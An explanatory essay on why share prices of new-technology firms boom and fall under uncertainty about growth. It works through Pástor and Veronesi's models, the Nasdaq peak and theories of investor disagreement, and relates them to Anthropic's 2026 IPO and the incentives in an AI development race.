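# Technology valuation booms under uncertainty and their effect on the AI race

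## From uncertainty to share prices to the AI race

A valuation boom is a period when the prices of firms working on a new technology rise much faster than their current earnings or assets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, and by the end of the day investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

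Share prices have surged and later dropped around many new technologies. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, give electronics in the early 1960s, biotechnology in the 1980s and the internet in the late 1990s as examples. They propose an explanation that, unlike the usual one, doesn't require investors to be irrational: nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be, and changes in the nature of that uncertainty can cause both the rise and the fall.

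An AI boom affects more than investors' savings, because the money it raises pays for the chips and data centres that companies use to train their most capable models. If those companies are racing one another, more money may lead them to work faster and take less care.

### What goes into a share price

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. Its buyer gives up money now for payments that will come later, if they come at all. Standard theory, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013) explains it, bases the share's value on the stream of payments that investors expect, with distant payments counting for less than near ones. The discount rate, the yearly return that investors require, determines how much less. In symbols,

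P = E[D₁]/(1 + r) + E[D₂]/(1 + r)² + E[D₃]/(1 + r)³ + …

where P is the price today, E[D₁] is the payment that investors expect in one year's time, E[D₂] the payment they expect in two years' time, and so on, and r is the discount rate.

The return investors require affects the value of distant profits much more than near ones. At a discount rate of 8 percent, $100 due next year is worth $92.59 today, and at 12 percent it is worth $89.29. But $100 due in twenty years is worth $21.45 at 8 percent and only $10.37 at 12 percent. So a rise from 8 to 12 percent barely changes the value of a firm that earns its money now, but can halve the value of one whose profits are two decades away, like most young technology firms.

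If payments grow at a constant yearly rate g, and g is lower than r, the long sum simplifies to P = D₁/(r − g). Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and investors require a 10 percent return. The share is worth $50 if investors expect no growth, $100 if they expect 5 percent a year, and $250 if they expect 8 percent. If the required return then rises to 11 percent while expected growth stays at 8, the price drops from $250 to about $167. Prices can therefore rise or fall sharply without any change in the firm's business, because either expectations or the required return changed, and an outsider cannot tell which from the price alone.

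Anthropic had lost money in the first half of the year, but Ro (2026), in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and 'existential risks to humanity'*, likewise pointed out that a valuation depends less on past earnings than on the earnings investors expect. In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, Aswath Damodaran (2026), who teaches valuation at New York University, sorted the contents of the company's prospectus under revenue growth, profitability, reinvestment and risk. Growth and profitability raise the payments that shareholders can expect. Reinvestment lowers them for a time, since money spent on computing power cannot go to shareholders, and much of the risk enters through the discount rate. Damodaran found reasons for both optimism and pessimism under every heading, which suggests that two careful valuations of such a company can differ widely.

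Valuations are often measured by the market-to-book ratio, which is the market value of a firm divided by the accounting value of its capital. Suppose a bakery's ovens, fittings and cash are worth $200,000 in its accounts, and a buyer offers $600,000 for the business. The ratio is 3. The buyer would pay the extra $400,000 for things the accounts leave out, such as loyal customers, a good recipe and the prospect of a second shop.

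The market-to-book ratio can be misleading for AI developers, because accounts record physical equipment better than ideas and include only what a firm owns or already owes. Damodaran noted that Anthropic's financial statements show little investment in computing power, although the company reports commitments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it in future years. A developer that rents its computers will have a small book value, and so a high market-to-book ratio, even if investors are realistic about its prospects.

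### Risk that investors can shed, and risk that they cannot

Not all risk raises the discount rate. If a burst pipe closes one café for a month, the owner loses a month's income, while nearby cafés probably gain some customers. This is idiosyncratic risk, which affects a few firms and which investors can remove by holding many others. A recession is a systematic risk, which affects the whole economy. People everywhere eat out less and every café loses income at once, so someone who owns a small piece of a hundred cafés is hardly safer than someone who owns one.

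Suppose the yearly return on each of 100 firms typically strays from its average by 40 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to the other firms. An investor who puts equal amounts into all of them faces a typical swing of 40/√100, or 4 points, because good and bad luck largely cancel. If the firms also share a swing of 15 points, adding more firms doesn't reduce it.

Shares in a single bank carry both company-specific and market-wide risk. *Systematic risk*, a guide from Hong Kong's investor education council (IFEC), gives the example of a bank listed in Hong Kong. The bank's earnings outlook and financial stability are specific to it, but its shares also move with the Hong Kong market as a whole. Anthropic faces similar risks. According to its prospectus, its five largest customers bring in a quarter of its revenue, so losing one would hurt Anthropic and perhaps help a competitor. Damodaran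 also raised the possibility that companies will cut their spending on AI agents in bad times, in which case Anthropic's income would fall when most other investments were also doing badly.

Investors care about the difference because they can shed idiosyncratic risk at almost no cost, so they demand a higher return only for bearing systematic risk. The textbook version of this idea is the Capital Asset Pricing Model, in which, as the Royal Swedish Academy explains, shares that do well when the whole market does well must offer a higher return on average. Economists still argue about how to measure systematic risk. A new technology firm can have extremely uncertain prospects and still not face a high discount rate, provided that its performance has little to do with that of other firms.

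A risk can also change from one kind to the other. While only a few small firms use a technology, its failure hurts only their shareholders. Large-scale adoption is the point at which the wider economy switches to the technology. After that, a disappointment would reduce nearly everyone's income, and spreading money across many firms would no longer protect investors much. This change is central to Pástor and Veronesi's account of booms.

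### Three claims in one word

People who call a boom a bubble may be claiming that prices later fell, that prices were too high given what investors knew at the time, or that the technology was useless. A fall in prices doesn't prove either of the other two claims, though people often make all three at once and treat the fall as proof.

A hypothetical small firm has a design for a new battery. The battery has a one in four chance of working, and if it fails, the shares are worthless. If it works, it is equally likely to be excellent, making each share worth $300, or merely good, making each share worth $100. A working battery is therefore worth $200 a share on average, and before anyone has built one, the right price is a quarter of that, $50. (The risk is idiosyncratic and the wait is short, so discounting hardly matters.) The firm then builds a prototype that works, and the price jumps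 to $200. A year later, tests show that the battery is good but not excellent, and the price drops to $100.

At every stage the price was exactly right given what anyone could know, even though it looks like a bubble on a chart. The price quadrupled and then halved, and people who bought at the top lost half their money. But the battery works, and car makers may be buying it by the million.

In other cases, too, one claim can be true without another. A buyer can overpay for a sound house, and prices can stay too high for years before they fall. In its neutral sense, a bubble is only a rise and later fall in prices, so calling it irrational requires separate evidence. Pástor and Veronesi describe a price pattern that "looks like a bubble but there is nothing irrational about it".

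Each claim needs different evidence. A price record can show that prices fell. To judge whether a technology was useless, we have to know who used it and what they gained, which may take decades to become clear. The claim that prices were too high is the hardest to test, because we have to work out both what investors knew and what return they should have required. The Royal Swedish Academy says that nobody can detect a malfunction in any market without some idea of reasonable compensation for risk. So when prices fall, one economist may infer that investors had been too optimistic, and another that they had come to see the same profits as riskier. Economists who blame excessive optimism also have to explain why more realistic investors did not bet against it and bring prices down sooner. The common answer is that such investors cannot borrow enough, or hold out long enough, to move the market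 on their own. In 2013 the Academy considered it too early to say how much of the long swings in share prices came from mispricing and how much from changes in risk.

### From a high valuation to less safety, in four links

The worry that a boom could make AI more dangerous depends on four causal links: uncertainty raises valuations, high valuations bring in capital, capital sharpens competition, and competition reduces what developers invest in safety. If each link independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a 41 percent chance.

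Uncertainty can raise share prices because a shareholder can lose no more than the purchase price but may gain many times that amount. But if the uncertainty is about the whole economy, investors will demand a higher return, and the higher discount rate can cancel this effect. A high price is also weak evidence that uncertainty caused it, since investors may have good reason to expect large profits. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) quoted an observer who attributed the first day's price swings to "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits. Such disagreement doesn't show that individual investors are uncertain, because each may be confident in their own forecast.

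A higher valuation does not automatically bring a company more capital. The company receives money when it sells new shares, but not when those shares later change hands. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they ended the day at $97.17, but the difference went to the people who had bought them. A high price does help indirectly, because the next sale will raise more money per share, and staff and the owners of other companies may accept shares in place of cash. AI developers may also get capital through circular financing, in which a chip maker or cloud company funds a developer that then buys from it. This money depends on the supplier's finances as well as on the developer's valuation. A developer with large cash reserves can also keep spending for some time after prices fall. Damodaran put Anthropic's cash at $114 billion even before the share sale. A bust is therefore a large fall in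 valuations that also cuts the money available for new investment.

Capital affects competition chiefly through capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need these assets more than anything else. When capital is easy to raise, more companies may become frontier developers, or those that trail may catch up. But if chips or electricity are scarce, the extra money may only bid up the price of the same supply. Damodaran names a shortage of computing capacity among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. One company may also attract most of the money and leave its rivals behind, in which case a boom would weaken competition.

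An AI race is competition in which being first or ahead is worth so much that each developer feels pressed to move faster. Whether AI competition is like this depends partly on how easily customers can switch models. Anthropic argues that businesses which build Claude into their operations will not abandon it. If that is true, the developer that signs them up first gains a lasting advantage. If businesses can switch in an afternoon, a lead of a few months is worth much less. Developers can feel pressure to hurry even when being first brings little advantage, because they may wrongly believe a rival is about to overtake them.

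Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or time that a developer devotes to lowering the chance of harm from its models. In a race, time may be the hardest of these to give up, because a rival can get ahead during each week of testing. But competition does not have to reduce safety investment. Business customers may refuse a model that behaves unpredictably, and a developer with plenty of capital may be able to fund both faster development and more testing than a poor one.

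This is hard to settle partly because nobody can measure safety investment well. Company accounts have no standard line for it. Much of the work also has commercial value. Training a model to follow its instructions reliably, for example, makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell, and there is no agreed way to divide the cost. Even with perfect figures, one would have to choose between the amount spent on safety and its share of total spending. If a developer's total spending grows from $1 billion to $10 billion while its safety spending grows from $100 million to $300 million, its safety spending has tripled but fallen from 10 percent of the total to 3 percent. Which measure matters depends on whether the danger grows with total spending, and nobody knows that with any precision. A large safety budget may also provide little protection if the methods are poor.

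Delay is even harder to measure, because no invoice records it. An outsider would have to know when the developer would have released the model if safety had not been a concern. A two-month delay may result from extra safety tests, a late delivery of chips or an ordinary software fault, and the company has an incentive to mention whichever cause makes it look best.

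## Why uncertainty about growth raises share prices

Uncertainty about growth can make a share worth more for purely mathematical reasons, even if investors agree with one another and make no mistakes. It can also raise the share's price when investors disagree and those who think the share is too expensive have no easy way to act on that view. Both explanations fit many of the same facts, but they differ on whether buyers in a boom are paying too much.

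### The arithmetic of uncertain growth

Dividing both sides of the constant-growth formula, P = D/(r − g), by next year's payment, D, gives the price as a multiple of that payment:

P/D = 1/(r − g)

Suppose investors require a return of 10 percent and know that payments will grow by 6 percent a year. The share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06), or 25 times next year's payment. Now suppose they think growth rates of 3 percent and 9 percent are equally likely. The share would be worth about 14 times the payment at 3 percent growth and 100 times at 9 percent, and the average of those two values is about 57. The price more than doubles, although average expected growth is still 6 percent.

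This happens because the formula is convex, meaning its graph gets steeper as growth rises. Raising growth from 6 to 9 percent adds 75 to the multiple, while lowering it from 6 to 3 percent subtracts only 11.

A few years later, investors learn that growth is 6 percent. The multiple drops from 57 to 25, a fall of 56 percent, even though growth is exactly what they had expected on average. It drops because the chance of 9 percent growth is gone, and that chance had added far more to the multiple than the risk of 3 percent growth had taken away.

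Prices can also swing before anyone learns how fast growth will be. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* gives the example of a share whose $1 dividend may grow by 1 or 9 percent a year. The share is worth $55.56 if the two rates are equally likely, but its price drops to $46.67 if the chance of fast growth falls to 40 percent.

These examples assume that growth continues forever. No firm can outgrow the economy indefinitely, and the formula's price rises without limit as g approaches r. A more realistic version limits the unusual growth to twenty years, after which payments grow by 3 percent a year in every case. If growth for those twenty years is known to be 6 percent, the share is worth 19.7 times next year's payment. If it is equally likely to be 3 or 9 percent, the share is worth 21.1 times that payment. Uncertainty now adds 7 percent to the price, compared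 with 129 percent before. If the unusual growth can last forty years, uncertainty adds 21 percent. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how long investors think the unusual growth can last.

A similar problem affects an example in Pástor and Veronesi (2004), *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, the working paper behind their 2006 article. Other economists had objected that internet firms would need implausibly fast growth to justify their prices. Pástor and Veronesi replied that the objection assumes that growth is known. At a discount rate of 20 percent, a share priced at 50 times its dividend needs growth of 18 percent if growth is certain. If growth is instead equally likely to be any rate in a fixed range, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the average needs to be only 13.06 percent. But that range runs from about 6 percent to just under 20, so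 much of the reduction comes from growth rates that almost equal the discount rate. Pástor and Veronesi use the example only to convey the idea, and value actual firms with a model in which exceptional profits end.

### Young firms

They had developed the idea earlier, in *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2002), which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2003. Many newly listed American firms had valuations that looked hard to justify. More than one in ten of those that listed between 1962 and 2000 ended their first year worth over seven times their book value.

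The simplest version of their model has a firm whose book value grows at an unknown rate g until a date T. By then competitors have caught up, the firm earns only an ordinary return, and its market value equals its book value. Today's market-to-book ratio is therefore the average of e^((g − r)T) over all the values that g might take. If investors' beliefs about g follow a bell curve with mean ḡ and standard deviation σ, the ratio works out to

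M/B = e^((ḡ − r)T + σ²T²/2)

The last term is the contribution of uncertainty, and it is always positive. When σ is 3 percentage points, this term raises the ratio by about 5 percent if competitors need ten years to catch up and by about 20 percent if they need twenty.

Compounding explains the result. A firm with $1 million of capital that grows by 10 percent a year has $2.59 million after ten years. If the growth rate is instead equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent for all ten years, the firm ends up with either $1.63 million or $4.05 million, which is $2.84 million on average. The uncertain firm has more capital on average, so it is worth more today if investors discount both firms at the same rate. In the model they do, because the risk is idiosyncratic, meaning that what investors learn about one firm's average profitability is unrelated to the state of the economy.

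Investors learn a little more about a firm's long-run profitability from each year's earnings. Uncertainty should therefore shrink as the firm ages, and its market-to-book ratio should fall too, fastest in the early years. The effect should be stronger for firms that pay no dividends, because money paid out as dividends cannot compound inside the firm.

American data from 1963 to 2000 fit both expectations. Pástor and Veronesi found that a typical one-year-old firm was valued over 5 percent higher than an otherwise identical two-year-old firm. Among firms that paid no dividends the gap was over 12 percent, and between one-year-old and five-year-old firms it was almost 27 percent.

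Age is only a stand-in for uncertainty, and young firms differ from old ones in other ways. Investors may expect young firms to earn more, or they may be too optimistic about them, in which case the shares should do badly later. The link between age and valuation remained after Pástor and Veronesi controlled for current and future profits and for later returns. This is decent evidence that uncertainty itself has an effect, though differences of 5 or even 27 percent are small compared with those in a boom.

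### How much uncertainty would justify the Nasdaq's peak?

Many young technology firms list their shares on Nasdaq, an American exchange. Its main index peaked on March 10, 2000, when the firms on it were together worth 8.55 times their book value. Pástor and Veronesi asked how uncertain about growth investors would have had to be to justify that price.

An analyst normally uses beliefs about profits to calculate a price. Pástor and Veronesi worked in reverse, starting with the price and solving for the uncertainty about average profitability. To do this, they had to assume how much more profitable investors expected Nasdaq firms to be than firms on the older New York exchanges, NYSE and Amex. They also needed a value for the equity premium, the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares in general over safe bonds. Finally, they assumed that competition would end the exceptional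 profits at some unknown date, on average twenty years away.

Some amount of uncertainty can justify almost any high price, so a match with the price alone proves little. The useful part of the exercise is a second check. If investors are very unsure about long-run profits, each piece of news changes their minds a lot and prices swing widely. The model therefore gives a figure for volatility, the typical size of the swings in yearly returns, which Pástor and Veronesi could compare with the real one. With an equity premium of 3 percent, they obtained these combinations:

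| Expected extra profitability of Nasdaq firms (points a year) | Uncertainty needed to match the price (points a year) | Volatility this would produce (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.06 | 85.8 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 71.8 |
| 2 | 4.04 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 36.1 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 27.7 |

Actual volatility was 41.5 percent in March 2000 and averaged 47.0 percent over the year. With extra profitability of 3 percentage points, the model matches both the price and the volatility. If the same investors had been certain about profits, the model would give a market-to-book ratio of only 4.87 and volatility of 24.5 percent. Option prices implied that traders expected volatility of around 50 percent over the following month.

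The result depends on a low equity premium, which leaves more of a firm's value in the distant future, where differences in growth have had the most time to compound. Premiums of 2 and 4 percent give similar results with slightly different beliefs about profits. But if investors had demanded a 6 percent premium and expected 3 percentage points of extra profitability, the uncertainty needed to explain prices would have produced volatility of 97 percent, about twice the actual figure. A low premium was a reasonable assumption, since a 2001 survey of 510 academics gave a median estimate of 3 percent. However, the premium may have been low because investors had become careless about risk, and the exercise cannot rule that out.

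The 3 points of extra profitability are harder to accept. At the end of 1999 Nasdaq firms were earning about 10 percent a year on their book value and NYSE and Amex firms almost 19 percent, so investors would have had to expect Nasdaq firms to overtake them. Pástor and Veronesi note that stock analysts were forecasting much faster earnings growth for Nasdaq firms, 28.8 percent a year against 15.1 percent. They also found that the firms on Nasdaq in 1972 out-earned the others over the next 27 years, but by only 1.35 points a year.

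Pástor and Veronesi's model assumes that market value equals book value once competition arrives, although the average NYSE or Amex firm was worth 1.77 times its book value. Using 1.77 instead helps their case, because investors then need to expect only 1 point of extra profitability, which is within the historical record. Their case is weaker if competition arrives after 15 years on average instead of 20, because investors must then expect 5 extra points. Ruling out extreme growth rates makes less difference. When Pástor and Veronesi excluded growth rates more than two standard deviations from the average, the required uncertainty rose from 3.38 to 4.04 points, but they could still match both price and volatility.

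Pástor and Veronesi also valued twelve well-known firms individually. Microsoft's share price, at almost 19 times book value, required no extra profitability to justify it. Yahoo's, at 78 times, required 4 percentage points. They calculated that the beliefs behind Yahoo's price implied a 1 in 152 chance that its average profitability over the next 12 years would match Microsoft's over the previous 12. Amazon's and Priceline's prices were the hardest to justify. Both firms were making enormous losses, and investors had to expect about 10 percentage points of extra profitability for years to come. Since the same method justifies some prices much more easily than others, it doesn't support a single verdict on the whole Nasdaq.

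Pástor and Veronesi also tested this explanation by comparing firms. For each of 2,691 Nasdaq firms, they calculated how much uncertainty would justify its share price and compared that with the part of its volatility that did not come from the market as a whole. Firms that needed more uncertainty to justify their prices tended to have more of this volatility, with a correlation of 53 percent. Two-thirds of the firms needed no uncertainty. The high prices were concentrated in a minority of firms, mainly in the internet, biotechnology and telecommunications sectors.

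In this model, uncertainty about a whole exchange raises the discount rate. Increasing uncertainty from zero to 4 percentage points raises the extra return that investors demand on Nasdaq shares from 5.36 to 6.62 percent. This offsets only part of the gain in share prices, because Nasdaq firms were still a small part of the economy. Their dividends paid for less than a seventh of 1 percent of American consumption in 1999. Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model covers what happens when a technology grows beyond a small part of the economy.

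Pástor and Veronesi's model attributes the fall in prices mainly to bad news about profits, rather than to investors simply learning that growth was average. The news had a large effect because investors had been so unsure beforehand. Nasdaq firms' profitability dropped from 9 percent in 1999 to −3 percent in 2000. In the model, investors respond by cutting their estimate of extra profitability from 3 percentage points to 0.9, and the market-to-book ratio drops from 6.9 to 3.4. The actual ratio dropped to 3.5. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) also finds that profits collapsed along with prices. Uncertainty, by Pástor and Veronesi's own estimate, was higher at the end of 2001 than at the end of 1999.

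Pástor and Veronesi show that a set of defensible beliefs would have justified peak share prices. They don't show that investors in the late 1990s held those beliefs, or claim that those investors were fully rational.

### When pessimists cannot bet against a share

Investors who think a share is too cheap can buy it, but those who think it is too expensive and don't own it must sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. Shares can be hard to find and expensive to borrow, and a short seller's losses have no limit if the price keeps rising. Many pessimists therefore stay out of the market, so their opinion doesn't affect the price.

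Ana and Ben each belong to a large group of investors who think alike. Both are looking at an online company that will make a single payment to shareholders in two years. In one year it will report either that it has gained many users or that it is earning more from each user, and everyone thinks the two reports equally likely. Ana believes that users matter most. She will value the share at $140 if users have grown and at $60 otherwise. Ben believes that earnings per user matter most, so he will value it at $60 if users have grown and at $140 otherwise. Today, each expects a payment of $100 on average. (Interest is zero, to keep the numbers simple.)

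After the report, one group will value the share at $140 and the other at $60. If short selling is impossible, the optimists bid against one another until the price reaches $140. If short selling were cheap and easy, the pessimists' sales would push the price down towards $100.

Ana and Ben can both work out in advance that somebody will pay $140 next year, whichever report comes. Competition among buyers therefore raises the price to $140 today, although neither group currently expects the company to pay out more than $100. The extra $40 is the value of being able to resell. The average estimate of the payout stays at $100 whichever report comes.

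The economist Edward Miller described how optimists come to set the price in 1977. Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, turn his argument into a formula. Investors' estimates of a share's value are spread evenly between μ − κ and μ + κ, so that μ is the average opinion and κ measures disagreement. Investors also want a discount c for bearing the share's risk, and c grows in proportion to the number of shares that they have to hold. If nobody can sell short, the price is

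P = μ − c, when κ is no greater than c

P = μ + κ − 2√(κc), when κ is greater than c

If the average estimate of a share's value is $100 and the discount is $10, more disagreement raises the price even though the average stays the same. The price is $90 when disagreement is small, $100 when estimates range from $60 to $140, and $130 when they range from $10 to $190.

Miller's argument covers a single moment. In 1978, J. Michael Harrison and David Kreps added the motive of buying shares to resell them later. In their model, today's price is the most any group of investors will pay for next year's dividend plus next year's resale price. Scheinkman and Xiong explain that if another group might become more optimistic later, the price must exceed even the most optimistic investor's valuation of the dividends.

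Harrison and Kreps did not explain why investors disagree. Different information isn't enough, because fully rational investors who started from the same beliefs would treat an offer to sell as evidence that the share is worth less. Scheinkman and Xiong (2003), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, therefore assume that investors trust their own judgement too much. Two groups see the same news, but each places too much weight on a different part of it, so they take turns being the more optimistic. At each switch, the group that is now more optimistic buys the shares and also gains the right to resell them. Small differences of opinion can support a large overpricing because the opportunities to resell are so frequent.

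Uncertainty affects prices less directly here than in the growth formula. Investors have more room to disagree about a new technology with no track record, but they can be very unsure and still agree with one another, in which case they have nothing to gain from reselling.

### Telling the explanations apart

Volatility, the main check in the Nasdaq study, is consistent with both explanations. Prices swing when uncertain investors learn about growth and also when optimism passes from one group to another. The 53 percent correlation across firms has the same weakness, since the hardest firms to value are probably also the ones people disagree about most.

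Trading volume favours the explanation based on disagreement among investors. Internet shares made up 6 percent of the value of the American stock market during the boom but 20 percent of its trading, according to figures that Scheinkman and Xiong cite. Heavy trading is essential to their theory. Pástor and Veronesi's model has a single representative investor and so no trading. They suggest that investors who received different signals about future profits would trade more when uncertainty was high, which is plausible, but they leave modelling this to future work.

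The explanations differ most clearly in the later returns they predict. When growth is uncertain and shares are priced correctly, buyers earn a fair return on average. In the example with growth of 3 or 9 percent, half of such shares lose 75 percent of their price and half gain 75 percent. When buyers pay for the chance to resell, later returns are too low on average. If the payment in Ana and Ben's example averages $100, buyers who pay $140 lose 29 percent on average. Hirshleifer and Daniel (2015) argue in *Overconfident investors, predictable returns, and excessive trading* that overconfidence can explain why investors trade so aggressively even when this brings them high risk and low net returns.

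A single boom, however, is weak evidence of whether investors overpaid. Firms that depend on the same technology tend to succeed or fail together, so a whole sector may crash through bad luck even if its shares were fairly priced. Distinguishing bad luck from overpayment would take data from many booms, including those that ended well and are rarely remembered as booms.

A sharper test uses events that change who can sell without revealing anything about growth. After a company first lists its shares, founders, staff and early investors usually have to wait some months before they can sell. When this lock-up ends, many more shares can reach the market. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) models a market in which buyers pay extra for the chance to resell. When more shares can be traded, more buyers are needed to hold them, so the price no longer depends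 on only the most eager. In the model, overpricing, trading and volatility all fall, and the price drops when the lock-up ends. Hong and colleagues report that this is consistent with what happened to internet shares. Uncertainty about growth alone would not explain a drop on a date that everyone knew in advance. The test isn't perfect, because heavy selling by insiders may itself be bad news about the company.

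Uncertain growth can justify part of a share's price while the hope of resale adds the rest. A company that sells new shares at the top raises the same money whichever explains the price. But selling new shares lowers the price more when it depends on disagreement, because the company has to find less enthusiastic buyers. In the example with estimates from $10 to $190, doubling the number of shares cuts the price from $130 to about $105, a fall of 19 percent. If everyone agreed, the price would fall from $90 to $80, or 11 percent.

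## How prices can fall when a technology succeeds

In Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, a technology may work so well that the whole economy switches to it. Investors can then no longer avoid its risk by holding other shares. Good news about the technology first raises the share prices of the firms that use it and later lowers them, although nobody ever expects prices to fall.

In 2025 the Foundation for Advancement of Research in Financial Economics (FARFE) gave the paper its Ross Prize. In its *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize*, FARFE suggested that the same price pattern might be emerging in AI shares. Six months later, Gutierrez and Ready argued that the fall in prices results from one simplifying assumption.

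### Trying a technology before adopting it

The model economy starts with a single large sector that uses an old technology. A new technology appears in year 1, and a few firms begin to use it. They form a new sector so small that its results don't affect anyone's total wealth. All firms reinvest everything they earn until year 30, when people consume the accumulated wealth.

The new technology would change the economy's average productivity, defined here as yearly output per dollar of capital, by an unknown amount ψ. Average productivity is about 12 percent with the old technology. People's initial best estimate of ψ is zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so they think the new technology is as likely to lower productivity as to raise it. They revise the estimate as they watch the new sector's results, but they learn slowly because those results also vary for other reasons.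 After eight years the standard deviation is still about 3.5 points.

In year 9, people decide whether to convert the old sector to the new technology. Conversion uses up 10 percent of the sector's capital and is irreversible. Pástor and Veronesi prove that converting on the first day would be a mistake because it would add risk for no expected gain. People can first try the technology on a small scale, which costs nothing and may reveal that it is good.

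People adopt the technology if their estimate of ψ, written ψ̂, passes a threshold:

ψ̂ ≥ −log(1 − κ)/A₂ + ½(γ − 1)A₂σ²

Here κ is the conversion cost, σ is the remaining uncertainty about ψ, and γ measures how much people dislike risk (Pástor and Veronesi set it at 4). A₂ is roughly the number of years the economy would benefit from the gain. It equals τ − (1 − e^(−φτ))/φ, where τ is the number of years left and φ is how fast productivity moves towards its average. With 21 years left, A₂ is 18.2.

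The first term on the right is the gain that would just pay for conversion, about 0.6 percentage points a year. The second term, compensation for risk, adds 3.3 points. People therefore adopt only if they expect a gain of at least 3.9 points. Over eight years of learning, their estimate of the gain typically moves by only about 2 points in either direction, so reaching the threshold takes an unusual run of good results. The chance of adoption is about 2 percent at the outset.

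### When good news lowers prices

A higher estimate of ψ raises the profits that investors expect from the new sector, which Pástor and Veronesi call the cash-flow effect. But it also makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology and that its risk will become systematic. Investors therefore demand a higher return, which is the discount-rate effect.

While adoption is out of the question, the logarithm of the new sector's market-to-book ratio contains the terms

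A₂ψ̂ + ½A₂²σ²

The second term is the usual gain from uncertain growth. At the start A₂ is 26.2 and σ is 0.04, so this term equals 0.55, which multiplies the ratio by 1.7. If the economy adopts the technology, the expression becomes

A₂ψ̂ + ½A₂²σ² − γA₂²σ²

The last term is the penalty for systematic risk. In year 9, A₂ is 18.2 and σ is 0.0347, so the penalty is 1.59, which divides the share price by almost 5. Raising the required return by 7.6 percentage points a year for the remaining 21 years would lower the price by the same amount.

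Suppose that in year 9 a share in the new sector would be worth $100 if the estimate of ψ were still zero. If the estimate is just under 3.9 points, the economy doesn't adopt the technology, and the share is worth about $202 because the firm's prospects are better. If the estimate is just over 3.9 points, the firm's prospects are almost the same, but the economy adopts the technology and the share is worth only about $41.

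In the early years, adoption is so unlikely that one good result hardly changes its probability, and prices rise with expected profits. Later, each good result makes adoption much more likely, and prices fall because the rise in the discount rate outweighs the rise in expected profits. The old sector's market-to-book ratio declines gradually from the start, because the risk of a switch raises its discount rate long before the switch can raise its profits. Its share prices still rise at first and fall later, but much less than the new sector's.

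In the model, people adopt a technology even when it makes their own shares less valuable, because they care about the wealth they will eventually consume, and adoption raises that wealth by enough to compensate for the risk. Today's price for a claim on that wealth can still fall because the claim has become riskier.

Firms rarely keep the whole gain from a new technology, since competition eventually passes it on to workers and customers. Pástor and Veronesi also tried a version of their model in which the gain in profits ends early and workers receive the rest. The rise and fall in prices is weaker if the other assumptions stay the same, but it doesn't disappear. Wages are part of people's wealth too, so a disappointing technology would still make everyone poorer.

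### Why nobody expects the fall

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 possible histories of this economy. About 2 percent, or roughly a thousand, ended in adoption. On the average path through those adoption histories, the new sector's market-to-book ratio fell by 2.9 from its peak over five years. The ratio fell by more than 7.8 in 5 percent of them, and the fall took less than 2.6 years in 10 percent.

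The other histories had no boom or bust. The ratio drifted down a little as people became surer that the technology was nothing special.

Across all 50,000 histories, investors earned on average exactly the return they had required. The rise and fall in prices appears only when the histories that ended in adoption are singled out, and investors at the time couldn't know which those would be. The day before the decision, with the estimate very close to the threshold, the share in the example would trade somewhere between $41 and $202. Slightly disappointing news would raise the price, and slightly encouraging news would lower it. Investors accept this gamble at a fair price. A historian who studies only adopted technologies will see only the cases in which the price fell.

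This argument also applies to real history. Economists study railways and the internet because they spread, and pay less attention to airships, which Pástor and Veronesi mention as a technology that survived on a small scale. Hindsight can also make the theory look better supported than it is. A list of famous bubbles leaves out technologies that spread without a crash, so we can't use it to estimate how often success and falling prices go together.

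The rise and fall in prices are largest when a technology is very uncertain and spreads quickly, as is plausibly true of AI. Doubling the initial uncertainty makes the new sector's valuations start higher and fall further. Shortening the learning period from eight years to six also makes the rise and fall larger, because people adopt the technology while they still know less about it. Removing the conversion cost changes little.

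### Firms that raise one another's risk

So far, a single decision has covered the whole economy. Pástor and Veronesi also analyse a version in which each firm decides for itself to maximise its own market value. Each firm that adopts the technology makes the economy slightly more dependent on ψ. This raises the discount rate for all firms, but the adopting firm bears only a tiny part of that cost and has little reason to consider the rest. If all firms adopt, their combined market value falls, even though each was trying to raise its own.

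To make the firms move together, Pástor and Veronesi assume that a technology becomes more productive as more firms use it. Without this network benefit, their formulas imply that each firm would want to do the opposite of the others. A firm would adopt alone even if it expected to lose up to 0.5 points of productivity a year, because the uncertainty would raise the value of its shares without adding to systematic risk. If all the others had adopted, it would adopt only if it expected to gain at least 8.2 points.

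Pástor and Veronesi choose the size of the network benefit so that both thresholds equal the original 3.9 points. In the main calibration, this requires a benefit of 4.4 points a year, more than a third of the economy's average productivity. They chose this number for convenience rather than estimating it from data. The all-or-nothing switch depends on this choice, but adopting firms would raise one another's systematic risk even without it.

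### Railroads and the Nasdaq

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American railroads before the Civil War and on the internet. Many theories can explain falling prices, so they also looked at the new sector's beta, which is the typical percentage change in its share prices when the old sector's prices change by 1 percent. In the simulated revolutions, beta falls a little at first and then rises from 0.75 to 1.5 before adoption. Theories of irrational investors usually make no prediction about beta.

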